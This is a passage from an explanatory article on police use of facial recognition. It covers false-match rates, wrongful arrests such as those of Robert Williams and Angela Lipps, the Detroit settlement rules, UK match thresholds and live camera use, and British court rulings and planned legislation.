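| False matches per comparison | Innocent candidates | Culprits found, out of 500 | Share of candidates who are culprits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 100,000 | 490 | 0.5% |
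| 1 in 10 million | 1,000 | 450 | 31% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 10 | 300 | 97% |

Even the strictest threshold leaves ten innocent candidates, so detectives need other evidence that doesn't depend on the face. A person who compares the same two photographs adds little evidence, because the network has already searched millions of people for those who look most like the culprit.

### The arrest of Robert Williams

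In 2018 somebody stole watches from a Shinola shop in Detroit. Police had two blurry surveillance photographs of the thief, according to Metro Times. A facial recognition search flagged Robert Williams's driver's licence photograph as a likely match (White, 2024, *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*). A security contractor who had seen only the shop's video then picked Williams out of a set of photographs.

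A detective used this to apply for an arrest warrant. In January 2020 police arrested Williams at home in front of his wife and young daughters, and held him for 30 hours. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which represented him, describes his lawsuit in *Williams v. City of Detroit*. The suit alleged that the warrant application misled the magistrate who approved it by leaving out facts. The ACLU adds that Detroit had no policy on facial recognition at the time and had not trained its officers in the risks.

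Two identifications supported the warrant, one by software and one by a person, but nothing in the case showed that Williams had been in the shop. Both identifications relied on the same resemblance between Williams and the man in the video, so the second could not correct an error in the first.

### What the Detroit settlement changed

Detroit paid Williams $300,000 and changed its rules in a settlement filed in June 2024. The *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, 2024) includes the full police directives, which address nearly every step that led to his arrest.

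| What happened to Williams | What the directives require |
|---|---|
| Police searched for a shoplifter. | Police may search only in cases of homicide, robbery, sexual assault, aggravated assault or first-degree home invasion. |
| Someone who had seen only the video identified him. | Only someone who saw the suspect in person may view a lineup, and a supervisor must first confirm that independent evidence links the suspect to the crime. |
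| A match and a lineup led to a warrant. | An arrest or warrant request needs further independent, reliable evidence, and written approval from two commanding officers. |
| The warrant application allegedly left out facts. | A report on the search, including the original probe image and its defects, must accompany any warrant request. |

Two examiners and a supervisor must also sign off on each lead, and an officer who breaks the rules can lose their job. The search report must warn that if the suspect has no photograph in the database, any match is false. It must also state how many other photographs of the candidate the database holds and when each was taken. If a man has six photographs on file and only the oldest resembles the thief, his lawyer can ask why the other five did not match. The report is a rule trace for a rule that people carry out, so it works only if they fill it in honestly.

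Until June 2028, the court can enforce the agreement and the department may not propose weaker protections. Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024) notes that the settlement gave Williams and the ACLU only part of what they wanted.

The agreement also required the department to audit its past cases within 180 days. Auditors had to review every arrest or warrant that followed a facial recognition lead between February 2017 and August 2023, record whether independent evidence supported it, and notify prosecutors if none did. A complete audit would show how often detectives had relied on a match alone, a figure that no American study of wrongful arrests provides.

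Detroit has used the technology far less since the settlement. The department told BridgeDetroit that it made 28 searches for suspects in violent crimes in 2024 and nine in 2025, 91% fewer than in 2023. That implies about 100 searches in 2023. Fewer searches mean fewer chances of a wrongful arrest, but the figures don't show whether detectives followed the rule after the nine searches in 2025, or whether any violent crimes went unsolved because the department searched less. The department said it had no data on how many arrests or convictions the technology had led to, although the audit required it to identify every such arrest up to August 2023.

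### Arrests without other evidence

Most of what is known about compliance elsewhere in the United States comes from a Washington Post investigation published in January 2025. The reporters interviewed dozens of people and filed extensive public records requests, according to their account in the Online Journalism Awards' *Arrested by AI*. A summary on Slashdot says the sample was 23 police departments with detailed records of their facial recognition use. Fifteen of them, in 12 states, had arrested people after a match without any independent evidence connecting those people to the crime. In most cases this broke the department's own policy. According to the AI Incident Database, one police report called an uncorroborated result a "100% match", the same confusion of resemblance with probability.

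Christopher Gatlin of St. Louis was among those arrested. He could not pay a $75,000 bond and needed more than two years to clear his name. The Post counted at least eight wrongful arrests in the country.

The figure of 15 out of 23 counts departments rather than arrests, so a department that broke its rule once in a hundred cases is treated the same as one that broke it every time. The sample also left out departments without detailed records. As with judges who depart from risk scores, the number of violations does not show how many decisions were wrong, because some of the people arrested were presumably guilty.

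The number of known wrongful arrests is a minimum. An earlier Post investigation obtained records of more than 1,000 criminal investigations and found that suspects often did not know that police had used facial recognition, according to Biometric Update's *Police use FRT in exactly the ways critics fear*, and defendants can't challenge a search they don't know about. ACLU of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests* reports 14 publicly known cases. By September 2026, Clare Garvie of the Policing Project, a research group, put the total at at least 16. Some of the increase comes from older arrests that became public later.

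In one recent case, two police departments treated the same match differently. In spring 2025 a woman used stolen identities to take money from banks in Fargo and West Fargo, North Dakota. West Fargo police used Clearview AI's software, which matched the suspect to Angela Lipps, who lived about 1,200 miles away in Tennessee. Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother in* reports that, according to Lipps's lawsuit, West Fargo police declined to seek charges because nothing corroborated the match. A Fargo detective obtained a warrant. Lipps spent more than five months in jail before prosecutors dropped the charges in December 2025.

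Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* reports Lipps's claim that no witness, transaction or other record connected her to the thefts. Fargo denies that its detective relied on the match alone. But the city admits that its police had no written policy on facial recognition and no training of their own, according to Biometric Update's *Police deny legal wrongdoing in arrest prompted by false facial recognition match*. If Lipps's account is right, the rule worked in the department that applied it but no longer protected her once the match passed to a department without one.

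A court may now enforce the rule that a match is only a lead, after department policies failed to do so. In Florence, Kentucky, a detective arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for cheque fraud in 2024, allegedly based on a match alone. Prosecutors dropped the case after Osorio showed that he had not been at the bank. According to his complaint, the department's policy already treated matches only as leads. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that a federal judge allowed Osorio's lawsuit to proceed in November 2026, ruling that the constitution forbids arrests based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The judge also refused at this stage to give the detective qualified immunity, which often protects officials from such claims. This is an early ruling by one trial court, and nobody has yet proved the allegations against the detective,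 but if other courts agree, officers who ignore the rule will risk personal liability as well as discipline.

### A threshold that lasted a month

British police also treat a match as a lead, but the threshold for matches in their national database has been disputed. Forces search some 19 million custody images about 25,000 times a month. The National Physical Laboratory (2025) tested the software, and a government *Summary* (2025) reports that it returned the right person in over 99% of searches when that person was among the images searched. In some circumstances, the software was also more likely to return innocent people from certain demographic groups.

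Police chiefs learned in September 2024 that their facial recognition technology was biased against women, Black people and people aged 40 and under, according to Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. They ordered a higher match threshold, which greatly reduced the bias, but reversed the order a month later because forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches with a potential match from 56% to 14%, according to documents quoted in Techdirt's *UK Law Enforcement Pushed Hard To Maintain Access To Deeply Flawed Facial*. At 25,000 searches a month, searches with a lead would fall from 14,000 to 3,500. The percentages do not show how many of the lost leads pointed to culprits and how many to innocent people, and anyone choosing between the two thresholds would need to know that.

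The software enforced both thresholds correctly. The weak point was the specification, which police chiefs could change without telling the public or the data protection regulator, the ICO. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the ICO said it was disappointing to have heard of the bias only in late November 2025.

The government's summary says that people are protected from the bias because trained staff and an investigating officer examine every potential match. In January 2026 this safeguard failed Alvi Choudhury, a software engineer from Southampton. Police arrested him for a burglary in Milton Keynes after a search of custody images and held him for nearly ten hours, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition rollout widens as police oversight rules take shape*. Thames Valley Police said its officers had first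 made their own visual assessment. They had confirmed a resemblance that the network had already found, and their mistaken answer was treated as fact in the case, as the remote worker's "No" was in Austin. The force accepted in writing that bias in the technology may have contributed to the arrest. The Home Office plans to offer forces a replacement algorithm in 2027, which it says tests have shown to be free of bias.

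### Live cameras and watchlists in Britain

In live facial recognition, cameras in a public place scan passers-by and compare each face with a watchlist that police have drawn up in advance. An officer reviews any alert before deciding whether to stop the person, and the software deletes the data of people who do not match. Detroit's directive bans live facial recognition outright, and the NYPD's *Facial Recognition* (2026) states that the department does not use it.

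Small watchlists and strict thresholds keep the number of false alerts low. The Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition* reports 12 false alerts in a year in which more than three million faces passed the force's cameras, or about one per 250,000. Since the software compares each face with the whole watchlist, the error rate per comparison must be far lower. Even with a watchlist of 800 people, one false match per 100,000 comparisons would have produced about 24,000 false alerts. The published count does not include wanted people who walked past without triggering an alert.

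*Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) tested the live system for differences between demographic groups. According to the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy, the study found very few false positives, and no statistically significant variation by race, age or gender, at a threshold of 0.6 or above. But in London, the Met recorded ten false alerts between September 2024 and September 2025, and eight were for Black people, according to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*. If 40% of the people scanned were Black (an invented share), chance alone would produce eight or more out of ten only about 1% of the time. The algorithm may still treat all groups equally, because false alerts also depend on who is on the watchlist. A list with many young Black men on it will tend to produce false alerts for other young Black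 men.

None of the ten false alerts led to an arrest, and four of the people were not stopped. But a stop can be serious in itself. In February 2024 the system matched Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, to a watchlist image of his brother. Officers questioned him near London Bridge and threatened him with arrest when he declined to give fingerprints.

Police defend live facial recognition mainly by citing arrests. The Met made 962 in the same year, and over a quarter of those arrested were involved in violence against women and girls. By October 2025 its deployments had led to more than 1,400 arrests, and to charges or cautions for over 1,000 people, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025). These figures show that the system finds wanted people, but not how many of them officers would have found anyway. The campaign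 group Big Brother Watch (2025) objects that most of the people flagged were not wanted for arrest. Some were on watchlists for other reasons. For example, police check whether registered sex offenders are breaching court orders.

The strongest claim of a wider benefit comes from Croydon in south London, where fixed cameras led to 173 arrests between October 2025 and March 2026. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) reports that overall crime there fell by 10.5% compared with the previous year. Without comparing Croydon to a similar area that had no cameras, it is impossible to tell how much of the fall the cameras caused. Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight* reports that the government keeps no central record of arrests or convictions from live facial recognition, which would make a national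 comparison difficult.

### From Bridges to a new law

British courts have required police to write down who may be on a watchlist and where they may use facial recognition cameras. Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, was near two deployments of the cameras in Cardiff and challenged South Wales Police. The force's watchlists of 400 to 800 people included suspects, people wanted on warrants, and anyone "of possible interest" for intelligence purposes. In *R (Bridges) v The Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal ruled for him on three grounds. The rules left officers too much discretion over locations and watchlists, the force's data protection assessment was deficient, and the force had not taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The court did not find that the software was biased, and it held that the intrusion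 was proportionate because the possible benefits were great and the effect on Bridges was minor.

The Met's policy of September 2024 settles questions that South Wales had left open. Officers may deploy the cameras only in crime or missing-person hotspots, to protect events and critical sites, or where intelligence suggests that a particular wanted person will be present. The policy sets criteria for watchlists and requires senior approval and a proportionality assessment for each deployment. Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, argued that it still allowed cameras across much of London. The High Court of Justice rejected their claim in April 2026 in *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026), ruling that the limits, taken together, prevented arbitrary decisions. The judges did not consider how well the technology works. The claimants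 planned to appeal, according to *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of facial recognition* (Starkey, 2026).

These limits are still police policy, which a force can rewrite. In November 2026 the government announced a law that would let police use facial recognition only when they believe wanted people could be in the area. The technology would have to pass independent tests for bias, and a new watchdog could ask a court to stop a force that broke the rules. The government plans to legislate through the Police Reform Bill.

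The plans would also extend live facial recognition to general immigration enforcement, according to Biometric Update's *UK plan to use LFR for immigration control tests limit of proportionality*. Many of the 13,845 responses to the government's consultation had asked for its use to remain exceptional. Larger watchlists would also mean comparing each passer-by with more people, so false alerts would increase if the match threshold stayed the same.
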